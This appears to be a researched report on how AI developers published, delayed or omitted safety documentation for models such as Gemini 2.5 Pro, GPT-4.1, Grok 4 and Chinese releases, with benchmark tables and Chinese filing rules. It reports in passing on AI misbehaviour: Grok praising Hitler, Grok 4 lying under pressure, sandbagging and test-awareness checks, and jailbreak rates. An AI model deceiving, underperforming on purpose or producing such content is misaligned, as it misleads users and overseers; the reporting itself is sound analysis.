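SecureBio also found that Astra scored about 61% on a test of practical virology knowledge, compared with 21.6% for human experts. Astra's score was about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra's, but it did worse than its predecessor on two other biology tests. The percentages exclude questions that the model refused to answer, so they are a better guide to what Astra knows than to how much help a member of the public could get from it.

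The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated December 1, added outside evidence after launch. The institute built a simulated company network without planting any route for an attacker, and had security experts review the design. Both models broke in. The institute had turned off their cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do, not what OpenAI lets customers do with them. Customers relying on the system card had to wait two weeks for this paper, though the card includes other findings from the institute.

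Anthropic again released its newest model in two versions, a public Fable and a restricted Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. The release page is dated November 9, and Mowshowitz published a long review of the system card on November 11, so the card was public within two days of launch, and quite possibly on the day itself.

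The card includes results from an exercise in which participants worked with Mythos 5.2 for up to 16 hours on a scenario involving either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario said they couldn't have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

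These results don't show how close the model is to the next threshold. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 hasn't crossed the higher biological threshold, but complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would have changed its mind. He disagrees with its decision on one of the autonomy thresholds, partly because METR estimates that AI is making research and development inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly as much as 3 times.

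A table that records only "numbers" for both companies doesn't show this kind of dispute. Anthropic and OpenAI also use different thresholds, so OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity doesn't mean that GPT-6.2 Astra is more dangerous than Mythos 5.2.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind is harder to classify because it released Gemini 4 in stages. On October 13, Dragan and Popa (2026) described the company's approach to Argon's safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), dated the same month, covers safeguards, monitoring after launch and controls on the model's own behaviour, and has at least ten pages on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It also has separate sections on outside testing and on whether Argon recognises tests or deliberately underperforms in them.

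Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on October 28, calling it its strongest model, with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity and long horizon capabilities" (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). It opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on November 10 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). The table leaves open whether Google published a separate card for Carbon because there is no firm evidence either way.

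If Google relied on the Argon report for Carbon, that would be a considerable gap, because cyber skills are one of Carbon's main selling points and one of the areas where results for a weaker model would be least useful. If Google published a separate card, whether it was late would depend on which launch date counts. A card from November 5, for example, would have come eight days after the announcement but five days before general release.

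xAI released Grok 4.7 on September 21. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) compares the model with rivals on eight measures of capability, from electrical engineering to legal work. It gives only two safety scores, neither with a figure for another model:

- 62.4% on a biosafety benchmark from LatchBio, which the company describes as the leading result
- 3.3% of risky requests let through on HackerBench, the company's own test of malicious cyber tasks

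Neither score counts as a dangerous-capability result in the table. HackerBench measures how often Grok's safeguards fail to stop a request, but not how much damage the model could do when they fail. The LatchBio score seems to reward both helping with harmless biology and refusing dangerous requests, so readers can't tell from 62.4% alone how often Grok refused.

The missing information on cyber skills matters more because the company has started giving selected security partners access to Grok 4.7's "red-team capabilities" for defensive research. It evidently thinks these capabilities are strong enough to restrict, but the release page includes no measurements of them.

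The page links to a usage policy and a general safety page but not to a model card, and a brief search did not find one. xAI does say that it tested several models for refusals and resistance to jailbreaks, and that Grok 4.7 was the strongest. An older card would be a poor substitute because Grok 4.7 has a larger base model than Grok 4.6 and an entirely new set of safeguards.

### The tally by type of developer

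Five of the 12 developers are US companies that mainly keep their flagship models closed: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic have a confirmed card for their newest flagship. A search found none for xAI, and the Google DeepMind and Microsoft cases are unresolved. The share with a card is at least 40%, and it would be 80% if Google DeepMind and Microsoft both have one and xAI does not.

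None of the four Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba) has both a confirmed newest flagship and a confirmed card for it. DeepSeek has a card for V4-Pro, but V4-Pro may not be its newest flagship. No search has shown that a card is missing for any of the four either, so this result can't be used to estimate how often Chinese companies publish safety documentation.

It is also unclear what came with the newest models from the remaining three developers, Meta, Amazon and Mistral. Meta, like DeepSeek, has a card for a model that may or may not be its newest.

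Several developers fit more than one group. Meta, Amazon and Mistral have all released both closed and open-weight models, so counting Meta and Amazon as closed developers would increase that group from five companies to seven. The Chinese companies also release open-weight models, although Alibaba keeps some models closed. Comparing "Chinese" with "open-weight" companies would count some companies twice.

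Two of the 12 (17%) are confirmed to have a card. If only xAI lacked one, the figure would be 11 (92%). That range is too wide to support any claim about the whole industry, and the groups are so small that one more confirmed card would raise a group's share by 20 to 33 percentage points.

### The Free Systems collection

The *Model Cards* site turns developers' model cards into trading cards so readers can compare models, assess the safety evidence and look for gaps in reporting. Its 28 entries cover models from nine developers. The entry for GPT-6 Astra, for instance, gives benchmark scores and a short description of the model's abilities.

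| Developer | Entries | Latest entry |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| Anthropic | 7 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 |
| Meta | 3 | Muse Spark 1.3, September 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | Gemini 3.8 Flash, September 2026 |
| Mistral | 2 | Le Chaton Fat, June 2026 |
| Thinking Machines | 2 | Inkling and Inkling-Small, July 2026 |
| xAI | 1 | Grok 4.6, August 2026 |
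| Moonshot | 1 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, August 2026 |

OpenAI and Anthropic account for 16 of the 28 entries (57%), and the two Chinese companies account for two (7%). Microsoft, Amazon, Z.ai and Alibaba have none. A collection of cards doesn't show how many models lack one, since a company with nine entries might have released nine models or 30. The counts therefore give only limited support to the idea that a few US companies do most of the documenting.

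The collection is also incomplete, since it leaves out Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview and xAI's card for Grok 4.1. Absence from the collection therefore isn't good evidence that a company publishes nothing or that a model, such as Grok 4.7, has no card.

The collection's entries don't correspond exactly to documents either. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have separate entries, but Anthropic published a single system card for both on September 1. Free Systems encourages readers to look for gaps within existing cards, which is a different question from whether a release had a card. For the snapshot, the collection is most useful as evidence that eight of the 12 developers have published at least one recent card. The ninth company in the collection, Thinking Machines, isn't among the 12.

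### Variants, updates and earlier dates

A table with one flagship per company misses most of what developers release. OpenAI published at least two other safety documents in the six weeks before the GPT-6.2 card. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 7, 2026) covers an update to two existing models, with tests of jailbreaks, prompt injection, mental-health conversations and deception. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 26, 2026) covers another variant, GPT-6.1 Terra, in much the same way.

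Counting only flagships gives OpenAI no credit for these documents, and it would hide a rival's failure to publish anything similar.

The result also depends on the date of the snapshot. On September 1, xAI's newest flagship was Grok 4.6, which had a card that Free Systems later included. A snapshot that day might have counted xAI as documented, whereas one in December records "not found". A single snapshot can't show whether xAI has changed its practice, is late with one card, or has published a card that the search missed.

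## US releases that went out with documents missing or late

Since early 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI have each released a prominent model without its own safety documentation. Google published its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after launch, and xAI took about six weeks to publish one for Grok 4. OpenAI decided not to write a system card for GPT-4.1, and it relied on the standard models' cards for several of the more powerful Pro versions of its models. None of the companies said it had skipped safety testing. When they gave a reason, they usually said a separate document wasn't necessary or wasn't due yet.

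| Release | Launch | What was missing | What came later | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | Model card | Short card after 22 days, fuller one after 34 | "Experimental" release |
| GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | System card | Some safety scores about a month later | "Not a frontier model" |
| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | Any safety report | Card dated August 20 | None at the time |
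| o3-pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro | June 2025 to March 2026 | Separate safety results | Some separate results for the next version, GPT-5.5 Pro | Same underlying model as the standard version |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Its own results for most severe risks | – | No material increase over Gemini 3.1 Pro |

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as beating rival models on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but published no safety results with it. On April 2, 2025, a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, Google still had not published a model card, according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025).

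Google gave its main explanation on April 3, when Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental." She said Google would offer the model in a limited way, improve it using feedback, and publish a model card at the production launch, with results from tests it had already run.

This makes some sense, because a card for a version that will change within weeks soon goes out of date. But the release was broad. As TIME pointed out in August 2025, Google had by then given the model to all of Gemini's free users, hundreds of millions of people.

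Google published the first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on April 16. Fortune counted six pages and TIME counted eight, with only a brief section on safety. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, who called the card "meager". He said test results might be missing because Google hadn't finished its tests, or because it had a new policy of holding results back until a model was available to everyone.

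On April 28, Google replaced the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card with a 17-page version that covered specific evaluations. Google concluded that the model had made "significant" though not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking. The model was still in preview, so Google wasn't holding everything back until general release. It may have finished some of the tests in the 12 days between the two versions, or it may just have responded to the criticism.

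Google's policy was to delay its most detailed report. The May version of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) stated that Google would publish one technical report per model family, after the 2.5 series became generally available. That report appeared in late June, about three months after the public started using the model. Bankston worried that one report per family would leave out specialised versions, such as those tuned for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model.

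Google's first card didn't mention any outside testing, and the April 28 version referred to "third-party external testers" without naming them. In August, Google told TIME that the testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis and the UK AI Security Institute. Google had done its own tests before launch, but it said the institute received the model only after its release on March 25, so a card published at launch couldn't have included the institute's findings.

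TIME got these answers while reporting on an open letter from 60 UK parliamentarians, which the campaign group PauseAI published on August 29. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a digital rights campaigner. They accused Google of breaking an international pledge and called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, lists their three requests:

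- define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model
- commit to a set timetable for publishing safety reports on all future releases
- name the government agencies and other outside groups that tested each model, and say when they did so

Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that Gemini models go through rigorous checks, including by the UK institute.

That reply was true but didn't answer the complaint about timing. Of the three requests, the first seems most useful, because Google's defence depended on its own definition of a launch. Under the parliamentarians' definition, a company couldn't delay a card by calling a widely used model experimental. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* also says that the "preview" Google offered on April 16 was essentially the same model as the experimental one. If so, Google could have published the card three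 weeks earlier with little risk of describing the wrong version.

Google's documentation was better for its next flagship model, Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's online list of model cards dates the model's card November 18, 2025, the day the model launched. The same month, the company published a separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) on severe risks, including weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and harmful manipulation. The letter may have contributed, but nothing in the public record shows that it did.

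### GPT-4.1

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, but some people had been using it for 11 days without knowing whose model it was. On April 3, OpenRouter, which gives software developers access to many companies' models, offered all its users a free model called Quasar Alpha. In *"Stealth" model* (2025), OpenRouter described it only as a prerelease from "one of the model labs" and warned that it would log every prompt and response for itself and the lab. On launch day, OpenRouter's *Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha Reveal* (2025) confirmed that Quasar Alpha and a second anonymous model, Optimus Alpha, were both tests of the full-sized GPT-4.1.

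During the anonymous preview, users had no safety documentation and no way to look up the developer's usage policy or track record. The model was mainly for coding, and anyone who pasted in confidential code was sharing it with a company they couldn't identify.

OpenAI officially launched GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson said in TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) that it was "not a frontier model, so there won't be a separate system card". According to Kahn and Nolan, OpenAI reasoned that o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. It released those two models, with a safety report, two days after GPT-4.1.

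For dangerous capabilities, this is a reasonable argument. If o3 is better than GPT-4.1 at biology and hacking, and OpenAI considers o3 safe to release, then GPT-4.1 is unlikely to add much danger. But readers had to trust OpenAI that GPT-4.1 was weaker in the areas that matter. OpenAI also promoted GPT-4.1 as a big improvement on GPT-4o, and reported that paid graders preferred its websites to GPT-4o's 80% of the time. Kahn and Nolan point out that GPT-4o's safety evaluation had found some risks, though these were below OpenAI's thresholds. Without a report on GPT-4.1, outsiders couldn't tell whether its risks were also below those thresholds.

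OpenAI also expected customers to replace GPT-4.5, a larger model, with GPT-4.1. It planned to withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API three months after GPT-4.1's release, because GPT-4.1 performed similarly or better on many tasks at a much lower cost (Willison, 2025, *GPT-4.1*). A model can therefore be important to customers without being its developer's strongest.

The argument is much weaker for a model's behavior. A less capable model can be more deceptive or easier to misuse than a stronger one, and o3's system card couldn't have shown whether GPT-4.1 was. Two outside teams independently found evidence that GPT-4.1 might be less aligned than GPT-4o, according to the *GPT 4.1* article on Kris Yotam's wiki. One was led by the Oxford researcher Owain Evans, and the other was at the security startup SplxAI. Mowshowitz liked the smaller GPT-4.1 mini but hated the precedent OpenAI was setting, according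 to the same article.

In May 2025, OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and gave a fuller defence of releasing the model without safety documentation. TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI's head of safety systems considered the model's safety issues substantial but different from those of frontier models. OpenAI also launched a Safety Evaluations Hub and promised to publish its internal safety evaluation results more often.

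The scores published with the ChatGPT release were mixed. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reports that GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 on human-written jailbreak prompts but only 0.23 on StrongREJECT, an academic jailbreak test, where it did worse than o3 and GPT-4o mini. A developer choosing a model in April would have wanted to know the StrongREJECT score. OpenAI either had these scores at launch or could produce them within a month, so a short system card would probably have taken little extra work.

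OpenAI stopped offering GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. According to its *Model Release Notes*, it made no change for developers at that time, so those who had built products on the model could keep using it.

Before GPT-4.1, OpenAI had also released Deep Research without a safety report. The tool, which searches the web and writes reports, came out in February 2025, and OpenAI said it had done "rigorous safety testing". TIME found that the safety report followed 22 days later, the same delay as for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

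### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 at a bad moment for the company's reputation. An earlier version of Grok had just praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on X. Users soon noticed that the new model sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI said it had investigated these problems and changed the model's prompts.

xAI didn't respond when Fortune asked whether Grok 4 had a system card. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) quotes two public comments on the release. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety and an adviser to xAI, denied that the company had done no safety testing and said it had run "dangerous capability evals", but he didn't give the results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and asked which tests xAI had run and whether the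 results called for more safeguards. Marks worked for a competitor, but his questions were fair, and Hendrycks's statement didn't answer them.

xAI eventually published a card, though the exact date is uncertain. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the words "Last updated: August 20, 2025", six weeks after launch. But TIME wrote on August 29 that xAI had yet to release any safety report for the model. TIME may have missed the card, or xAI may have posted it some days after the date on it. In the second case, the delay was more than seven weeks.

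The card is short, at seven pages plus references, but it does contain results for severe risks. With safeguards removed, Grok 4 did much better than human experts on two biology tests:

| Test | Grok 4 for developers | Grok 4 in xAI's apps | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 60% | 71% | 22.1% |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 47% | 44% | 38.4% |

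xAI called biology "the area of highest concern" and said it had deployed filters for biological and chemical weapons. These tests measure knowledge, and a high score doesn't show that someone could build a weapon with the model's help. Still, for at least six weeks xAI had on the market a model whose biggest risk, by its own later account, it hadn't told the public about.

Grok 4 answered almost none of the harmful requests in xAI's own test, even when the testers used jailbreaks, but it complied with 14% of malicious tasks in a test of AI agents. It also contradicted its own beliefs 43% of the time in a test that puts models under pressure to lie. xAI hadn't evaluated radiological or nuclear risks, and argued that governments already restrict the relevant information and materials.

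The card doesn't establish how safe Grok 4 was in July. The tests covered the versions "now available" to customers in August, and xAI found that its instructions to the model greatly reduced both deception and harmful answers. xAI had changed those instructions at least once after launch, and it didn't say when it ran the tests or switched on the biology filters. People who used Grok 4 in its first weeks may therefore have had a considerably less safe product than the one described in the card. Hendrycks was probably right that xAI had tested the model before release, but the card doesn't prove it.

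At launch, xAI also sold Grok 4 Heavy, a more powerful version for subscribers paying $300 a month (Glover, 2025, *With Grok 4, Elon Musk Promises a Smarter, More Capable AI*), but the card doesn't mention it.

xAI's documentation then improved. In its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated September 19, the company stated that it had evaluated the model before release. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) followed in November. For the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), in April, xAI described both of the modes in which the model could run, which it hadn't done for Grok 4 Heavy. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) even has a public changelog, which shows that xAI corrected results on several tests, including HackerBench, within five days.

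Grok 4.7 appears to have no card, but after a year of fairly regular ones, this looks more like an exception than a continuation of what happened with Grok 4.

### OpenAI's Pro versions

OpenAI's Pro versions are harder to classify because a relevant system card usually exists. A Pro version uses the same trained model as the standard one but spends more computation on each answer, partly by working on several attempts in parallel. It costs more, takes longer and tends to score higher.

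When OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025, it referred readers to the o3 system card because both versions used the same underlying model. In the GPT-5 card that August, it described results for the standard reasoning model as "strong proxies" for the Pro version and said it hadn't rerun the safety evaluations in the Pro setting. It made an exception for biology, where the standard model was already close to a threshold and extra computation could raise scores.

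No such exception appeared for GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 or GPT-5.4 Pro on March 5, 2026. The card released with GPT-5.4 Pro covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking, the standard reasoning version. OpenAI published capability scores showing how much better GPT-5.4 Pro was at difficult questions, but customers could not tell from these whether it was also better at answering dangerous questions. OpenAI may have tested this privately.

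Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had already objected to how the company handled o3-pro. He argued that a *system* card should cover more than the underlying model, and that if OpenAI had decided a full assessment wasn't worth the time, it should have said so.

A good argument in OpenAI's favor is that a determined user can roughly imitate a Pro version by asking the standard model the same question many times and picking the best answer. If OpenAI has made the standard model safe against such users, it has already dealt with much of the risk from Pro. Some of its tests also allow for repeated attempts. In its hacking challenges, for example, OpenAI counts a task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds.

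OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), from April, makes it possible to check the argument, because it includes a few separate results for GPT-5.5 Pro:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge relevant to biological threats | Below 80%, excluding refusals | 81.67% | 80% for human experts |
| Biochemistry | 32.32% | 39.26% | 30.97% for GPT-5.4 Thinking |
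| Professional hacking challenges | Too high for the test to be informative | Not run | – |

On the first test, GPT-5.5 Pro passed the expert baseline but the standard model did not. A reader who saw only the standard result would have wrongly concluded that Pro also fell short of experts. OpenAI mentions the Pro score in one sentence and leaves it out of the chart. On the second test, GPT-5.5 Pro improved on GPT-5.4 Thinking by 8.29 points, about six times the standard model's gain but still far below the 30-point jump that OpenAI had said would need further investigation.

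Neither result would have changed OpenAI's main decision, because the company was already treating GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 as High for biological and chemical risks and had applied the corresponding safeguards. The differences would matter more for a model just below a threshold, as GPT-5 was in 2025.

Extra attempts can make a larger difference in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5 solved 66.7% of its expert-level tasks on a single attempt and 90.5% when given five attempts, with margins of error of 13 to 16 points. A Pro version wouldn't necessarily gain that much, because it has to select the correct attempt. But the institute found that performance was still rising at the highest computing limits it used. OpenAI partly accounted for this when it checked whether GPT-5.5 reached its Critical cyber threshold, by giving the model a lot of computation and days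 to work.

A standard model's card can therefore cover a Pro version's training data and usage policy, and probably most of its ordinary refusals. It is not a safe substitute for testing the Pro version's dangerous capabilities, especially when the standard model scores just under a threshold or an expert baseline. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI generally relied on the standard model's results but tested Pro separately where the extra computation might matter, which seems reasonable. OpenAI had already done this for GPT-5 and could have done the same for GPT-5.4 Pro, seven weeks before GPT-5.5.

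Google's list of model cards includes a separate card, dated August 1, 2025, for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. The list has no separate card for any later Deep Think version.

### Gemini 3.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon

As of July 2026, Google had apparently published no report on Gemini 3.5 comparable to its separate report on Gemini 3 Pro. But this was weak grounds for complaint at the time, because Google had not released Gemini 3.5 Pro, the model that would most obviously have needed one.

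The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models* reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro was still missing when Google introduced three smaller models on July 21. The forecasting company FutureSearch found that Google's public model catalogue and price list did not include Gemini 3.5 Pro, and that Google DeepMind's site still described it as coming soon. By late November, Google had moved on to Gemini 4, and its list of model cards still had no entry for Gemini 3.5 Pro.

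Gemini 3.5 Flash, a faster and cheaper model, was available from May and did have a safety card, which Google's list dates May 19. The newsletter *Model Drop* (2026) wrongly said in its May 20 issue that Google hadn't published one. It also criticised Google for not disclosing its "Preparedness Framework classifications", but that is OpenAI's safety framework, and Google has a different one.

The *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) contains little information about the model itself. Google refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card for nine topics, including training data, known limitations and safety policies, and to the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) for severe risks. Google reports its automated safety results only as changes from Gemini 3 Flash, such as a 3.9% improvement on text, so readers can't tell from this card how often either model produces harmful content.

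Google says that Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below all the severe-risk thresholds in its framework, and that Gemini 3.5 Flash had no "meaningful new capabilities" relevant to them. It made a similar argument in the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, where it could point out that Gemini 3 Flash was less capable than Gemini 3 Pro. The argument for Gemini 3.5 Flash needs more support, because Google says in the same paragraph that the model "excels at agents and coding", and these skills are useful for cyberattacks. Google ran extra cyber tests and concluded that the model was below the threshold, but it didn't include the results, so readers can't check how close the model came.

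One of the July models may be an example of what Bankston had warned about. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* announced a cybersecurity model, 3.5 Flash Cyber. Google's list has entries with the same date for the other two models, but not for this one. Google may have covered it in one of the other cards, but readers would especially want separate cyber results for a model built for cyber work.

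On November 23, 2026, the same list had an entry for Gemini 4 Argon but none for Gemini 4 Carbon, the stronger model that Google had opened to the public on November 10. Google had listed the Gemini 3 Pro card on launch day, so a gap of almost two weeks makes it more likely that Carbon, too, was released without its own card. However, the list could have been out of date, or Google could have extended the Argon report to cover both models.

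### What case reports can establish

These cases show that leading US developers sometimes release important models without adequate safety documentation. The companies also explained their decisions on the record, so outsiders can test what they said. For example, Google's "experimental" label was hard to reconcile with hundreds of millions of users, while OpenAI's argument about Pro versions was partly right.

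But these cases can't show how often this happens, because nobody chose them at random. PauseAI's UK director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that his group was worried about other companies too, and had focused on Google because it was nearby (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London). Reporters also have reason to focus on famous companies and their biggest models, and a card that comes out on time is rarely news. Google's list has 16 Gemini cards with 2026 dates, and most of them received far less attention than the one missing card in March 2025.

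Calculating how often this happens requires the total number of releases as well as the number of known cases. For example, if journalists and campaigners had found five poorly documented releases, the rate would be 25% out of 20 releases and 2.5% out of 200.

Case reports can claim that a document is missing when it exists, or overlook one that is missing. *Model Drop* wrongly reported a missing card, and TIME may have done the same with Grok 4. The lack of safety results for GPT-5.2 Pro attracted little attention for almost three months, until OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, also without them. Outsiders have probably missed other omissions in cheaper versions and unannounced updates, since they overlooked one in OpenAI's most expensive product.

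The selection also makes comparisons between companies unreliable. Google and OpenAI appear more than once partly because they release many models and get a lot of press coverage. Anthropic's absence is consistent with its long system cards, but doesn't prove that it has documented every update. The reporters and campaigners who publicized these cases mostly write in English about US companies, so a lack of similar stories about Chinese developers would be weak evidence of what those developers publish.

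Individual cases are also weak evidence that public criticism gets companies to publish missing documents. Google published its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro a week after Nolan and Kahn's article, but it had already promised one. xAI published its card about a month after Fortune's article on Grok 4 and never said why it had decided to do so. Companies also faced growing pressure of other kinds in the same period, including legal pressure, which became central to a later dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

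## What Chinese developers publish and what they file with the state

Chinese developers have published safety results for only a small share of their models, but Chinese law requires them to test their public AI services and send the paperwork to the government. Those filings are confidential and deal mainly with forbidden content, so a model can pass an official test without the public learning how much it could help with hacking or biological weapons. In the second half of 2026, three developers changed how they release powerful models, and DeepSeek's changes went furthest.

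### A count of 857 releases

The best figure for China comes from SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California. It reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026, according to *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), a summary of a Reuters story in China Economic Review. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun.

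| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for the specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| The same, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The remaining 13 releases presumably had some safety disclosure but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model.

Unlike the five scoring projects, SemiAnalysis started from a list of releases. The nine companies averaged 95 releases each, so the list must include many small, specialised or slightly different models, which partly explains why the result is so low. SemiAnalysis also needed to match each result to a specific model, so a safety report on a whole model family might not have qualified.

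These choices probably can't explain the whole result. Even if only one release in ten was important enough to need its own safety results, and all 31 published results belonged to that group, only about 36% of the important releases would have had results, and about 10% would have had them at launch.

There is no matching count for US companies, so the 3.6% figure doesn't show how far Chinese companies lag behind them. It also doesn't show how much testing the Chinese companies did privately.

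### Filing a public AI service

Some of that private testing is compulsory. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, reports that over four years China combined mandatory registration and testing of models with technical standards that experts from industry, universities and government write together. The early rules mostly concerned how AI creates and spreads information online.

The central regulation is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. It covers companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice, this applies to nearly every public chatbot. The process usually works like this:

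1. The company tests its training data and the model's answers against a technical standard.
2. It sends the provincial CAC office an application form, a self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. The provincial office reviews the file and tests the service.
4. The national CAC makes the final decision and issues a filing number.

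The current national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, grew out of a technical document from February 2024, which set these minimum requirements:

| Test | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| People check the training data | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| People check the model's answers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
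| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last test is there because a company could otherwise pass by making its model refuse almost everything.

The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. It also tells companies to pay attention to models that can deceive people or copy themselves, and to the use of AI for malware and biological or chemical weapons. But it sets no test or pass mark for any of these dangers.

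The CAC publishes a list of approved services that gives each one's name, company, province, filing number and date. It doesn't publish the self-assessments, questions or scores, and companies don't have to either. A company could file a long self-assessment, receive its number and publish only a page of benchmark results when it launches the model. Even if the CAC released the self-assessment, readers would mostly learn how the model handles politics, pornography and discrimination.

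Publishing a model's weights doesn't seem to require a filing by itself. The Interim Measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Most large Chinese developers also run a chatbot, so they file for that. But the filing covers the chatbot together with its filters, and people who download the weights get the model without those filters. Customers abroad therefore get little protection from the Chinese approval process.

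The government has other ways to stop a release. Hogue-Spears argues in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* that Beijing would need to add very little to its existing compliance system to control a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. This is convincing for chatbots, which already need approval, but less so for downloadable models, which would require either a new rule or informal pressure to control.

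The Chinese government has so far allowed developers to release powerful open-weight models. Tech Policy Press's *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials didn't see the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. But Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that Beijing may introduce a system that treats riskier models more strictly.

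In October 2026, the government also proposed export controls on some AI hacking technology. The controls would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware and restrict tools that help find software flaws, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that researches and tests AI safety, judged in its newsletter *AI Safety in China* that the controls would not end open-weight releases.

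Companies can also sign up for safety tests run by CAICT, the industry ministry's research academy for information and communications technology. CAICT invited Chinese companies to register for its first batch of 2026 assessments, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in the ChinAI newsletter. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that CAICT extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks in February 2026. This brought its tests closer to what Western system cards cover.

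### The commitments of December 2024

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, a set of public promises from a national industry alliance with close ties to CAICT. They promised to look for severe threats by attacking their own models, to be transparent about what their frontier models can and can't do, and to set up internal structures for keeping those models secure. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found these commitments very similar to the ones that companies, including Z.ai, had made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024.

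The transparency promise is loose enough that a signatory could arguably keep it by publishing benchmark scores and a paragraph on known weaknesses, with no results for severe risks. Still, the similarity to the Seoul text shows that Chinese companies were willing to endorse the same general ideas about severe risks as their Western rivals.

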